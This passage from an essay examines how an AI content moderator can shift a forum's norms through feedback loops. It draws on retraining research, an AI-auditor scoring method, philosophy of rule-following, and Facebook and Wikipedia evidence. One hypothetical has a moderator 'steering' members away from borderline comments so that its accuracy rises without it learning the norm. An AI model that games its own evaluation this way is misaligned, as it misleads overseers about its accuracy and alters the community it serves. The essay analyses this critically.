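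Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. An AI moderator could steer by frightening members away from borderline comments, which would leave it only easy cases to judge. Its accuracy would rise even though it hadn't learned where members draw the line. Faster convergence doesn't solve this problem. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents a method for finding stable points with exponentially fewer deployments, but a forum that used it could reach the wrong line sooner.

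*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) adds a true answer that the company cannot observe. The company trains each model on decisions that people made with the previous model's help. Quality rises to a stable point if people improve on the model's advice and falls to one if they make it worse. In both cases, the company sees only that people and the model agree.

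Sühr and colleagues' experiment had encouraging results. Participants chose items to pack into a knapsack of limited capacity, and those who received advice worth 72% of the best possible value achieved 89%. The researchers estimate that with repeated retraining, performance would settle at around 92%. However, they trained the advising models on optimal solutions instead of successive rounds of human decisions. Participants could also see the value of each solution, whereas a forum moderator has no comparable figure for checking her rulings.

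### Retraining on a model's own labels

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) has the most optimistic result. Hardt assumes that some part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model, such as a video's quality rather than how prominently the platform displays it. He proves that retraining, with suitable adjustments, converges towards this stable signal even if the model's influence is far larger. In his example, a click depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, and retraining still converges towards quality.

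But Hardt emphasises that retraining recovers the direction of the signal and not its absolute size, so it can rank items correctly while getting their values wrong. Correct ranking may be enough for a video platform, but a moderator also needs to know where on the scale to draw the line.

For language models that train on a mixture of real data and their own output, Hardt proves that the error itself disappears. If each round's data are 90% model output, the error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 a round and halves in about seven rounds. This is the two-line model with *a* = 0. A model that trains only on its own output keeps the same error. Keeping all the old data slows the correction. If 10% of each round's additions are real, halving the error then takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. A forum that trains on its entire log would thus correct an early mistake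 far more slowly than one that trains on recent rulings.

In Hardt's calculation, which assumes unlimited data, a model that trains only on its own output stays the same, but with finite samples it drifts. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies simple statistical models that are repeatedly fitted to their own output. The simplest case resembles estimating a coin's bias from some flips, flipping a coin with that bias, and estimating again. Chance errors accumulate until the coin always lands the same way. In some of their models, adding one outside data point per round was enough to prevent this collapse, however much data the model generated itself. A model that avoids collapse can still drift far from the truth.

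Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, deliberately produced the problem in an image classifier. For one class of images, they changed the training labels half of the time. If the classifier was right, the new label was its most probable wrong answer, and if it was wrong, the new label was the wrong answer it had given. The training loss rose briefly and then fell, as it does when learning goes well, but accuracy on that class ended between 23% and 50%, depending on how long the bias lasted. In separate tests, evidence aimed at a specific error corrected it better than the same amount of general data, but the researchers had to know which error to look for.

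These results depend on a source of truth that stays fixed while the model changes. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt that people are such a source. In *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), they argue that fresh human data cannot restore independence if AI advice has already shaped the people who produce it. In the two-line model, *a* represents that influence.

### A pull towards a fixed standard

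Suppose something also pulls the members towards a fixed standard, *r*, so that *h* becomes (1 − *a* − *b*)*h* + *am* + *br*. Let *r* be the original line, 0.50, and *b* be 0.02. The members' line still rises at first, to about 0.62 in round eleven. Then both lines move back towards *r*, but their distance from it halves only about every 108 rounds, or nine years of monthly retraining. Both lines will return to *r* as long as *w* is below 1, because *r* is now the only stable point. If *w* is 1, the classifier stays at 0.70 and the members settle at 0.68.

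The return is slow because the members' correction reaches the classifier only through the labels that people supply, which are a tenth of the total. If people supplied half the labels, the deviation would halve in about 49 rounds. The owners could achieve the same speed without any pull on the members by replacing 2% of the training labels with judgments that follow *r*.

An audit should therefore test the members as well as the AI moderator. Having people classify comments without seeing the AI moderator's answers prevents them from copying it. But by round ten, they would still agree with it on 99.4% of comments, because their own standard has changed. The owners also need to ask members to rejudge a random set of comments that people judged before the AI moderator arrived. Members would now reverse about 13% of the old judgments. A similar forum without an AI moderator could judge the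 same comments as a baseline.

Public reporting falls well short of this. According to the European Commission, companies must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, but these figures depend on the labels used to calculate them. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that independent experts told Facebook in 2019 to publish precision and recall for human and automated judgments, and not to use reversals on appeal as its only public measure of accuracy. Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample because users choose what to contest. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that outside dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, but that rate is weak evidence of how accurate the millions of undisputed decisions were.

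It is less clear what *r* could be if practice fixes the norm. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) models moderation as a feedback system that steers a platform towards desired values, but it takes those values as given. On the practice view, *r* has to come from some part of the practice that the AI moderator influences less than the rest. Rulings from before the moderator's arrival would qualify, but using them would hold members to an old norm that the members may have good reasons to change. An outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) describes its decisions as non-binding, can contradict a platform, but it is not the community whose practice fixes the norm.

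The best candidate is probably a regular vote in which members discuss a sample of borderline comments and then classify them without seeing the AI moderator's rulings. The AI moderator may still have influenced the voters. But *r* would then change only when members decided to change it, and drift is by definition a change they did not decide on.

### Scoring decisions by the rules

The written rules are another possible standard. Reddit's communities add their own rules to a common policy, and *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), by O'Herlihy and Català of Reddit, proposes scoring a decision by whether the rules support it. Scoring by agreement with past human decisions is a trap because, where the rules allow two answers, a system that picks one loses marks if a human moderator picked the other.

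Their method uses a second AI model as an auditor. The auditor receives the content, the rules, the community's precedents and a proposed decision. It must set out its reasoning, cite a rule, weigh the precedents, and state whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. It then grades the decision as clearly authorised, plausible under ambiguous rules, or indefensible. The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions graded clearly authorised or plausible, and the Ambiguity Index is the share for which the rules could also support the opposite decision.

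O'Herlihy and Català audited more than 193,000 decisions. Their two main sets were a random sample of 26,902 from 398 communities and a sample of 19,899 with extra contested cases:

| Measure | Random sample | Contested sample |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score against human labels (combines precision and recall) | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
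| Missed violations, by human labels, that the rules nevertheless allowed the model to leave up | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Decisions that matched the human label but were indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

The last row supports their case best because it contains errors that a test of agreement counts as successes. The gap between the first two rows is less informative than it looks because F1 covers only violations, while the index covers all decisions. Those include the many approvals, which are easy to defend because they need only the absence of a violation.

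The auditor may also favour the model it audits. O'Herlihy and Català argue that the high index is evidence against such a bias, but a biased auditor would also produce a high index. They ran the audit 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, and in 44 of them the grade crossed the boundary of indefensibility often enough to make the verdict unreliable. The auditor's grades correlated with people's ratings (0.66), but on only 30 cases. The defences also missed 29.9% of planted decisions with spurious justifications, and Reddit had not used the method in live moderation.

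People find such grading difficult too. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers compared models' conflicting decisions and judged which the policy better supported. Their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

O'Herlihy and Català count a disagreement as defensible if the model followed the written rules while the human moderator applied unwritten context. On the practice view, however, that context can be part of the norm, and a model that ignores it has made a mistake.

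The index also cannot detect drift where the rules are ambiguous. Suppose the forum's rules clearly forbid comments below 0.40 and clearly allow those above 0.75. Both lines could move to 0.633 while every decision remained defensible. More detailed rules would narrow that range. When O'Herlihy and Català audited 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, ambiguity fell from 18.2% with the rules' titles alone to 8.8% with short descriptions, and to 7.4% with the full text and examples. The forum could reduce ambiguity in the same way, provided that its moderators based the details on what members accept and not on what the AI moderator already removes.

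## Does the loop make the account circular?

The two-line model starts with an AI moderator that is too strict, which assumes the moderator can be mistaken about the forum's norm. The practice view seems to leave little room for such mistakes. If community practice determines what "no personal attacks" means, and the AI moderator's rulings are part of that practice, then the moderator helps set the standard it judges by. The charge of circularity could mean any of three things, and each needs its own answer.

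### Three charges

The definition charge concerns what it is for a ruling to be correct:

1. A ruling is correct if it fits the forum's practice.
2. The forum's practice consists largely of its rulings.
3. So whether a ruling is correct depends partly on that ruling.

Suppose the AI moderator removes "you people never learn" and the person who wrote it asks why that was correct. The owners answer that the removal fits how the forum treats such comments, and they show her a list of removals that includes her own comment. On a new forum with no other rulings, the practice would consist only of the moderator's first decision, so that decision would fit the practice whether it removed the comment or kept it.

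The error charge concerns whether a whole community can be wrong:

1. The forum's practice fixes what its norm means.
2. A practice can be mistaken about a norm only by departing from what the norm means.
3. Whatever fixes a standard cannot depart from it.
4. So the forum's practice cannot be mistaken about its norm.

If the AI moderator makes nearly all the rulings, it becomes nearly infallible. Suppose it removes jokes between friends for two years, until friends stop making them. A member who protests that the forum never meant to ban those jokes would then be wrong about the norm.

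The evidence charge concerns what the owners can know:

1. The owners check whether the AI moderator has learned the norm by comparing its rulings with members' judgments.
2. The AI moderator's rulings have shaped those judgments.
3. So the two would tend to agree even if the moderator had never learned the norm.
4. So their agreement is weak evidence that it has.

The evidence charge doesn't depend on the practice view. Someone who believes that the founder's intention fixes the norm escapes the other two charges. But if they check the AI moderator by asking the founder, two years of removals may have influenced her memory of what she meant.

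### Kripke's sceptic and the community's answer

Philosophers argued about the error charge long before automated moderation. Much of the argument starts from sections 185 to 242 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 185, a pupil has learned to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6. His teacher asks him to continue it beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. He insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can't refute him by pointing to the earlier numbers, because they fit "add 2 up to 1000 and then 4" as well as they fit "add 2". Further explanation might not help, since he could misunderstand that too.

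Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it. He adds that obeying a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is obeying it is not the same as obeying it. In section 241 he considers the objection that human agreement would then decide what is true. He answers that people agree in the language they use, not in their opinions. He compares this to measuring. If people's results varied wildly, they would not be measuring anything, but it doesn't follow that they can settle the length of a table by agreeing on it.

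Saul Kripke turned these passages into a sceptical problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it this way. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit both functions, and the sceptic can reinterpret the words of any instruction she gave herself in the same way. Her dispositions don't settle which function she meant either, because they are finite, include dispositions to make mistakes, and concern what she will say instead of what she should say. The sceptic lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, so if she still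 can't find the fact that made "plus" mean addition, there was no such fact.

The forum's log has the same gap. Suppose moderators have removed 500 sneers, all in threads of fewer than 1,000 comments. The log fits the norm "no sneers", but it also fits "no sneers in threads of fewer than 1,000 comments, and no compliments in longer ones". Engineers who train classifiers know this problem in practice, because many different classifiers can match the same log and then disagree about new cases.

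Kripke's solution, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for a fact about the individual and instead describe when people are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus". They are entitled to say it if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and his mistakes are not bizarre. A person considered alone has nobody to disagree with, so nothing separates her being right from her seeming right to herself.

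Crispin Wright drew a blunter conclusion in 1980, that individuals answer to the community but "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet". This fully concedes the charge that the account leaves no room for the community to be in error. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, quotes the remark and notes that Wright's later writings suggest he had given up the view.

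### Why agreement is not enough

Blackburn (1984) argues in *The Individual Strikes Back* that a sceptic who can defeat an individual can also defeat a community. Members have judged only a finite number of cases together, so they may have understood the rule differently and agreed so far by luck. He compares the members of a community to the successive moments of one person's life. If people cannot explain what makes someone faithful to the rule she adopted yesterday, they cannot explain what makes two people faithful to the same rule. Members could reply that they simply regard one another as sharing a rule, but then a solitary person may also regard herself as keeping to hers.

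Blackburn also imagines an orchestra in which no melody is better than another, so a player's note is wrong only if it clashes with what the others play. He says judgment is different, because if everyone else suddenly began to say that 57 + 68 is 5, a person who went on saying 125 would still be right.

Forum norms are more like the orchestra than like arithmetic. If every member of the football forum comes to find "you people" offensive and treats it that way, no further fact could show that the remark is acceptable there. But moderators also have to get ordinary facts right when they apply a norm. Suppose a forum forbids members to post other people's photographs as their own, and everyone, including the AI moderator, believes that a member stole a picture she took herself. They are all mistaken, which is consistent with the practice view because the forum's practice determines what counts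 as stealing a picture, not who took this one.

Boghossian's main objection is more serious because it concerns the classification itself. On a dark night he might call a horse-like cow a "horse", and so might 17,000 people with eyes like his. If the community's actual dispositions fix what "horse" means, the word means "horse or horse-like cow", and none of them has made a mistake. Forum members could share an error in the same way. Reading quickly on their phones, they may mistake a comment that quotes someone else's sneer for an attack, and an AI moderator trained on their reports will do the same. Everyone agrees that the comment is an attack, but each member would withdraw that judgment after reading the thread.

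Boghossian finds a related weakness in Kripke's test. Smith should not insist that Jones's sums agree with his own if Smith has reason to think he himself is drunk. The test must therefore be agreement with Smith when Smith adds reliably, which makes the mention of Smith unnecessary, because all that matters is whether Jones gives the correct sum. The forum's owners face the same choice when they score the AI moderator against reference labels, since they would not want it to agree with a volunteer who had been labelling comments for fourteen hours.

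These objections show that the practice view has to favour the judgments people make, and stand by, when they have looked properly. Boghossian doubts that anyone can identify the favoured dispositions without already relying on notions such as meaning. That would defeat a theory meant to explain all meaning from scratch, but the practice view only has to explain forum norms. The members already speak a language and can explain what reading a thread properly involves. They need norms about judging in addition to their norms about posting.

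John McDowell, in "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984), objects that Kripke and Wright reduce being right to responding as others do. He traces the whole problem to the assumption that people always understand a rule by interpreting it. Someone who has grown up in a practice usually just sees what the rule requires. An experienced regular hears the sneer in "you people never learn" as directly as she hears that the words are English. If McDowell is right, the log records people noticing sneers, or failing to notice them, and not just reactions that coincide. But his account explains how people can be right after others have initiated them into a practice, and it leaves open whether training a model on the practice's records is an initiation.

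### Coins, precedents and dates

The sociologists of science Barry Barnes and David Bloor accept that social life contains a circle but deny that this is a defect. Building on Barnes's work, Bloor (2016) argues in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* that a metal disc is a coin because people regard it, treat it and refer to it as one. Anyone who refers to its status as a coin is referring to how other people treat it, and those people are in turn referring to how others treat it. Each person's attitude is about something outside herself, but the system as a whole refers to nothing outside itself. The system is still real, since a person who has nothing that others will accept as money may go hungry.

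The ban on "you people never learn" could work in the same way, with each member treating the remark as unacceptable because the others do. The arrangement has substance because each member is responding to other members. A shopkeeper who accepted a disc only because he remembered accepting it before would not have a currency. An AI moderator weakens that condition if most of the rulings it learns from are its own, as in the forum's log, because each version of the model then learns mostly from its predecessor's rulings.

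Bloor (1997), in *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions*, also defends meaning finitism, the view that past applications of a term never settle the next one. Each application is a fresh judgment that a new case is similar enough to the old ones, and it becomes a precedent if others accept it. When the forum's moderators first saw a sneer in cartoon form, nothing in their earlier rulings compelled them to count it as an attack, and their decision to do so helped to make such cartoons attacks. George Wilson reaches a similar view in the debate about Kripke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that people settle what they mean by an expression only over time, and critics reply that this threatens to make meaning subjective. If finitism is true, an AI moderator helps to make the norm with every ruling, not only in hard cases.

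Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2009), in *Two concepts of attachment to rules*, object that Bloor treats a rule as a summary of separate decisions. They draw on John Rawls, who in 1955 contrasted such summaries with rules that make a move possible. Striking out, for example, is possible only within the game of baseball. Similarly, a program that deletes comments makes rulings only if the forum already has a practice of moderating and has given the program a role in it. This correction is fair, but it limits the AI moderator's influence very little, because once the program has that role, its deletions serve as precedents.

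A simpler answer to the definition charge is to date the practice, which works whether or not Bloor is right about precedents. Today's ruling is correct if it fits the practice up to yesterday, and it then joins the practice that tomorrow's rulings have to fit. Each ruling is tested only against earlier practice, so no ruling appears in its own test. The first rulings on a new forum have no local practice to fit, so the moderators must either decide what the norm will be or borrow the way people elsewhere use the words "personal attack".

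Dating the practice, so that each ruling is judged only by earlier ones, removes the logical circle. A causal circle remains because each ruling also helps set the standard for later ones. Suppose a ruling on a joke between friends fits the practice if it matches the majority of the last 100 rulings on such jokes, and moderators allowed the joke in all 100. An AI moderator then removes every new joke of this kind. Its first 50 removals are incorrect. Before the 51st, the record is evenly split. From the 52nd on, every removal is correct, although the moderator has learned nothing. Under the dated definition, the first 50 removals still count as incorrect because they are judged by the practice at the time.

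This count also leaves out every part of the practice except rulings. If members had appealed and mocked the removals throughout, the practice after the 51st removal would be disputed, not reversed.

### When a ruling is final but wrong

The dated definition allows a single ruling to be wrong. H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) explains how a ruling can be wrong even if nobody has the power to overturn it. Hart was answering theorists who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is, since no one can overrule the highest court. He imagined a game whose players first keep the score themselves and later appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer's job is still to apply the scoring rule, and he can do it badly even though his ruling stands. Hart contrasted this with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say.

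The forum's owners can likewise make the AI moderator's rulings final without making them correct by definition. A member whose joke was permanently removed can still say that the moderator got it wrong, and the others will understand her. But *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart also thought courts exercise discretion at the margin of rules and make new rules there. If the forum had never seen a remark like "you people never learn", and its earlier rulings supported either decision, the AI moderator would be choosing where to draw the line rather than finding an existing one.

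Hart also held that players can accept a few plainly wrong rulings and still be playing the same game. But if the scorer keeps ignoring the scoring rule and the players keep accepting the results, they are eventually playing a different game. Hart did not say how many wrong rulings this takes, and probably nobody could.

At that limit, the error charge is partly right. Once the forum's members have adopted the ban on jokes as their own and correct one another by it, nobody can truthfully say that the current norm permits the jokes. Members can still say that the norm used to permit them, that nobody decided to change it, and that the new norm is worse. Some people will feel that this is too little, and that a community must be able to get its own norms wrong in a deeper sense. They have a good case about arithmetic, but it is hard to say what the deeper mistake would be in a forum's rules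 of politeness, other than having a bad norm.

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) leaves more room for error before that limit. Brandom denies that a community judges as a single body. Only individuals assess what others do, and someone can assess each assessment in turn. For example, a moderator removes a comment, a regular criticises the removal, and another regular tells the critic that he hasn't read the thread. Even when members are unanimous, each can understand that they might all be wrong, because each distinguishes what people take to be correct from what is correct. This supplies the norms about judging that Boghossian's example of horse-like cows requires, and the members who misread the quoted sneer broke one of those norms.

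Brandom's reply works only if assessors can reject a ruling for reasons that do not come from earlier rulings like it. AI assessors may not be able to do this. Suppose that a second model decides appeals, a third audits them both, and the owners trained all three on the same log. Every assessment can still be assessed, but if the log labels friends' jokes as attacks, each model will probably approve removing them.

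### What agreement can still show

None of these replies answers the evidence charge, because the owners could know exactly what makes a ruling correct and still be unable to tell whether the AI moderator had learned the norm or produced it. A test result supports a hypothesis to the extent that the result is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the AI moderator passes a test if it agrees with members on 95% of comments. Before launch, it has a 90% chance of passing if it has learned the members' norm and a 10% chance if it hasn't, so an owner who starts with even odds should be 90% confident after a pass that it has learned the norm. Two years later, after members have adapted to its rulings, the chances are 99% if it had learned the norm as it stood at launch and 90% if it hadn't. Starting again from even odds, she should be only about 52% confident after a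 pass.

Boghossian allows that agreement within a community usually gives people some reason to accept a judgment, provided that the agreement is "non-collusive". Members who have learned from an AI moderator's removals what to object to have not reached their view independently of the moderator. Rulings by a single model are not independent of one another either, so a large number of them should not be counted as separate opinions.

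Bloor finds a similar loop in physics and chemistry. Textbooks print theoretical predictions beside measured values, such as 1.414 beside 1.418. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that these tables show readers what scientists count as reasonable agreement, for which there is no outside criterion. Theory also guides measurement. Chemists got inconsistent figures for the weights in which elements combine until they used Dalton's atomic theory to refine their techniques, and Kuhn spoke of self-fulfilling prophecies in the physical sciences. Still, scientists can't choose what the instrument reads, even though they choose how close is close enough. Similarly, the forum's owners can decide that 95% agreement is accurate enough, but they can't decide what members would have said if the AI moderator had never existed.

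The evidence charge is more or less serious depending on what the owners want to establish. The members' present judgments are good evidence of the forum's present norm, however the members came by them, but poor evidence of whether the AI moderator learned that norm from the members. Bloor observes that depositors' confidence helps to make a bank sound. But an auditor could not use that confidence to work out how much money was in the vault last year.

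### Who defers to whom?

People often use words whose meaning they leave to others. Hilary Putnam, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), said he could not tell an elm from a beech, though his words for them still referred to different trees. He called this reliance on experts the division of linguistic labour. Tyler Burge, in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), described a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argues that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, because the meaning of his word depended on his community's usage and not just on his own idea of it. A newcomer who thinks a "personal attack" must name its target, and who accepts the regulars' correction, is in the same position as the patient.

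The AI moderator's designers built it to predict what the forum's members would say about personal attacks, though it might look like the forum's expert on them. If every member defers to the moderator while it defers to them, the members' line and the moderator's line can meet anywhere on the civility scale, as in the two-line model. The forum's norm then depends on where the lines started or on chance.

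Putnam's experts don't have this problem, because botanists can examine an elm. Personal attacks have no hidden nature for an expert to discover. The closest equivalent is probably their effect on people. A forum could ask the targets of borderline remarks whether they felt demeaned, and count how many left. The results would give the members and the moderator something to consult besides each other, though they wouldn't settle which remarks count as personal attacks.

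A few members who don't defer to the AI moderator are enough to fix the norm for everyone else. Suppose the moderator adopts the average of the members' lines, 90% of members adopt the moderator's line, and the other 10% keep their own at 0.50. The moderator's line is then *m* = 0.9*m* + 0.1 × 0.50, and the only solution is *m* = 0.50, wherever the line started. If only 1% of members held out, the solution would be the same, though the forum would take longer to reach it. This is reassuring if the members who judge for themselves are experienced regulars from all parts of the forum. But if they work for the company that supplies the moderator and put the line at 0.70, the forum's norm will be 0.70.

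Deference in Burge's sense is also rarer than obedience. His patient defers by accepting that he had misunderstood the word. A member who avoids "you people" only because the filter deletes it has changed her behaviour but not her view of what a personal attack is. So as long as members continue to think about the norm for themselves, full mutual deference is less likely than one might infer from the forum's removal statistics.

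Philosophers have begun to apply Putnam's and Burge's ideas to language models. In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may refer to things because the words in its training text have the right history of human use. By that reasoning, the AI moderator could mean by "personal attack" what the forum's members mean by it, even though nobody has insulted the moderator. But the moderator can get this meaning from the members only if they have one. If they have come to mean by the phrase whatever the moderator removes, each side's meaning depends on the other's.

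### Does a participant have to answer for its rulings?

Defenders of the practice view also have to decide whether the AI moderator is one of the judges whose disagreement counts. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) distinguishes norm conformance from norm participation. An image-captioning model conforms to a norm if it reliably outputs "there is a tiger" for pictures of tigers. A participant treats the norm as a reason, which people can offer, request and challenge. If a woman says "there is a tiger" and her friend replies that it is only a large tabby cat, she has to defend her claim or take it back.

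Such repairs are a normal part of conversation. Schlangen cites a study across several languages which found that people attempt one about every 1.4 minutes. Sometimes people dispute the norm itself, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, regardless of how botanists classified them. Schlangen uses this point to argue against the suggestion that a sufficiently accurate system would be as good as a participant. That suggestion assumes that a single correct set of norms exists and that the reference labels contain it. Where people are still arguing about the norm, a high score shows only that the system's judgments match those of whoever supplied the labels.

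Schlangen's example was GPT-3 when he wrote that language systems could only conform. Current models can explain a ruling, consider a member's objection and reverse themselves, which covers much of what he hoped a better system would do. Whether this affects the community's practice depends partly on how the owners set the models up. If the AI moderator apologises for removing a joke and an hour later removes the same joke from another thread, the member's objection has had no effect on the practice.

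Schlangen's other requirement is about responsibility more than ability. Participants must take on commitments and suffer the consequences if those prove unwarranted. A human moderator who keeps removing harmless jokes loses the members' respect and perhaps her position. Schlangen holds that a system cannot suffer consequences, so the organisation that deploys it must take responsibility for its commitments. Claudine Verheggen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that only someone aware that she might be mistaken can have standards of correctness, and that this awareness can arise only from using language with another individual in a shared world. An AI moderator that argues with members about particular threads comes closer to meeting Verheggen's condition than one that only returns labels, though philosophers would disagree about whether it is aware of anything.

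The AI moderator can shape the norm without meeting either condition. Electronic line-calling systems in tennis make final calls, and players adjust to them, but no one thinks the system has a view on what "out" should mean. The forum's members can treat automated removals the same way. This leaves open how much weight members should give each removal when they ask what their norm is.

A reasonable test is whether members who disagreed had a real chance to object, and whether someone with the power to change the ruling had to answer them. That someone could be a person or, if its corrections last, an AI system for which a person takes responsibility. On the forum, a removal that a human moderator upheld on appeal would count for much more than one that nobody appealed. The 52nd removal of a joke between friends would still be a mistake if members had no way to contest the first 51.

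## What has automated moderation done to the norms of online communities?

Automated systems have helped moderate large online communities for about twenty years, so there is field evidence of their effects. But Wright (2022), in *Automated Platform Governance Through Visibility and Scale*, observes that much of the research treats moderation as a series of decisions and judges algorithms by their accuracy. Researchers who go beyond accuracy usually measure compliance (how often members follow a norm) or enforcement (how often someone acts against a violation). Few measure what members think the norm requires, the only one of these measures that bears directly on what the norm means.

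Suppose members of the forum post 50 sneers like "you people never learn" in the month before the AI moderator arrives, and volunteers remove 25 of them. A year later, members post 20 such remarks a month and the AI moderator removes 18. Compliance has improved and enforcement has risen from 50% to 90%, but every member might still judge the same remarks acceptable or unacceptable as before. Those who thought the remarks harmless may have stopped bothering to post them. To find out whether the norm had changed, someone would have to ask members to classify the same remarks at both times. Enforcement is still relevant because rulings are part of the practice, but it changes the norm only if members adopt the rulings as their own standard.

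### Deletions on Facebook

The best evidence on compliance comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which analysed 412 million public comments that US adults posted on Facebook in English between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from the default view. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment immediately and warned the author.

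Regression discontinuity compares comments that score just above a moderation threshold with comments that score just below it. The two groups are much alike, so if different things happen afterwards, the intervention is probably the cause. This lets researchers estimate the effect of a deletion without running an experiment in which they deliberately leave threats online.

In threads with no more than 20 earlier comments, deleting a comment reduced the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted by 0.95, from about 1.5 in similar threads just below the deletion threshold. When the deleted comment's author had no recent violations, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of that person's comments over the following week, down from an average of 0.23 for authors just below the threshold, and 0.19 fewer over four weeks. Deletions in longer threads had no clear effect, and neither did hiding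 a comment.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting, because the drop in commenting faded while the drop in violations persisted. The evidence is stronger for the effect on rule-breaking than for the lack of a lasting effect on commenting. After four weeks, authors were posting an estimated two fewer comments, but the margin of error ran from ten fewer to six more. Short threads also lost about 13 of the 28 comments they would otherwise have received, so some violations disappeared because the conversation was shorter, but interventions per comment still fell by roughly 30%.

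The people who changed their behaviour may not have changed their idea of incitement. Facebook's own interventions defined what counted as a violation, so the data can't distinguish a user who came to agree with Facebook from one who merely learned what it deletes. Other participants in short threads also broke the rules less, but they can't have learned this from the deletion, because Facebook left no sign that the comment had existed. They probably broke the rules less because they had one less provocation to respond to.

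### Reverts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's experience goes back further. In 2006, an administrator wrote a bot that looked for simple text patterns to stop vandals from adding a cartoon character's name to articles. By 2012, a bot called ClueBot NG was using machine learning to reject more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within seconds. Volunteers also used programs such as Huggle, which shows them suspicious edits one at a time and lets them revert (undo) each with a click. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) investigated whether Wikipedia's quality control methods were driving newcomers away.

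The researchers and some volunteers examined the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. From 2006 onwards, about 80% of newcomers were trying to help. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an early edit reverted rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing after two months fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

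This comes close to evidence of a changed standard, because the raters applied the same categories to every year and found that similar newcomers were rejected more often in later years. Halfaker and colleagues' impression was that most of the rejected newcomers had misunderstood Wikipedia's norms, and they suggest that editors might once have improved such contributions instead of removing them. But automated tools probably explain only part of the change. They made none of these reverts in 2006, and their share reached 40% only in 2010, well after the sharpest rise. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales had also urged editors in 2006 to put quality before quantity, and the community had tightened its rules on living people after a libel scandal. If editors chose to become stricter, the change in their norm was deliberate rather than a case of drift.

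The tools had a more distinctive effect on what happened after a revert. By custom, an editor whose change has been undone raises the matter on the article's discussion page. When newcomers did so in 2010, experienced editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time, while those who had used Huggle replied on average 7% of the time. In 2,250 cases, newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot had reverted them, but none of the major bots could reply. In these discussions, a newcomer can learn what a norm requires or persuade someone that it should change. In the University of Minnesota's *Wikipedia inadvertently causing its own decline in participation*, Halfaker said newcomers had to get past an "impersonal wall of semi-automated rejection".

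Halfaker and colleagues also found that Wikipedia's written policies had become harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, but by 2011 people were making only 16 a year. Editors also became more likely to revert changes to existing policies, especially changes by newer members. The data don't link this to automated tools. Wikipedia had introduced a formal review of proposals in 2005, and *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that wikis become more bureaucratic and more closed to newcomers as they mature.

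The wording of a rule is an unreliable guide to what members think it requires. Kiene and colleagues interviewed 40 leaders of communities on Reddit, on the fan-wiki platform Fandom and on independent social media servers. They adopted rules both to solve problems and to show other communities that their own was legitimate or distinctive. A forum might therefore copy a rule against personal attacks from a community it respects and continue to tolerate the same behaviour as before.

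TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, provide much stronger causal evidence, though only about enforcement. They studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning model called ORES estimated the probability that each edit was damaging, and an interface showed coloured flags beside edits above certain thresholds. People still decided what to revert. The researchers compared edits just below and just above each threshold, with these results for the English edition:

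| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Chance of a revert just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
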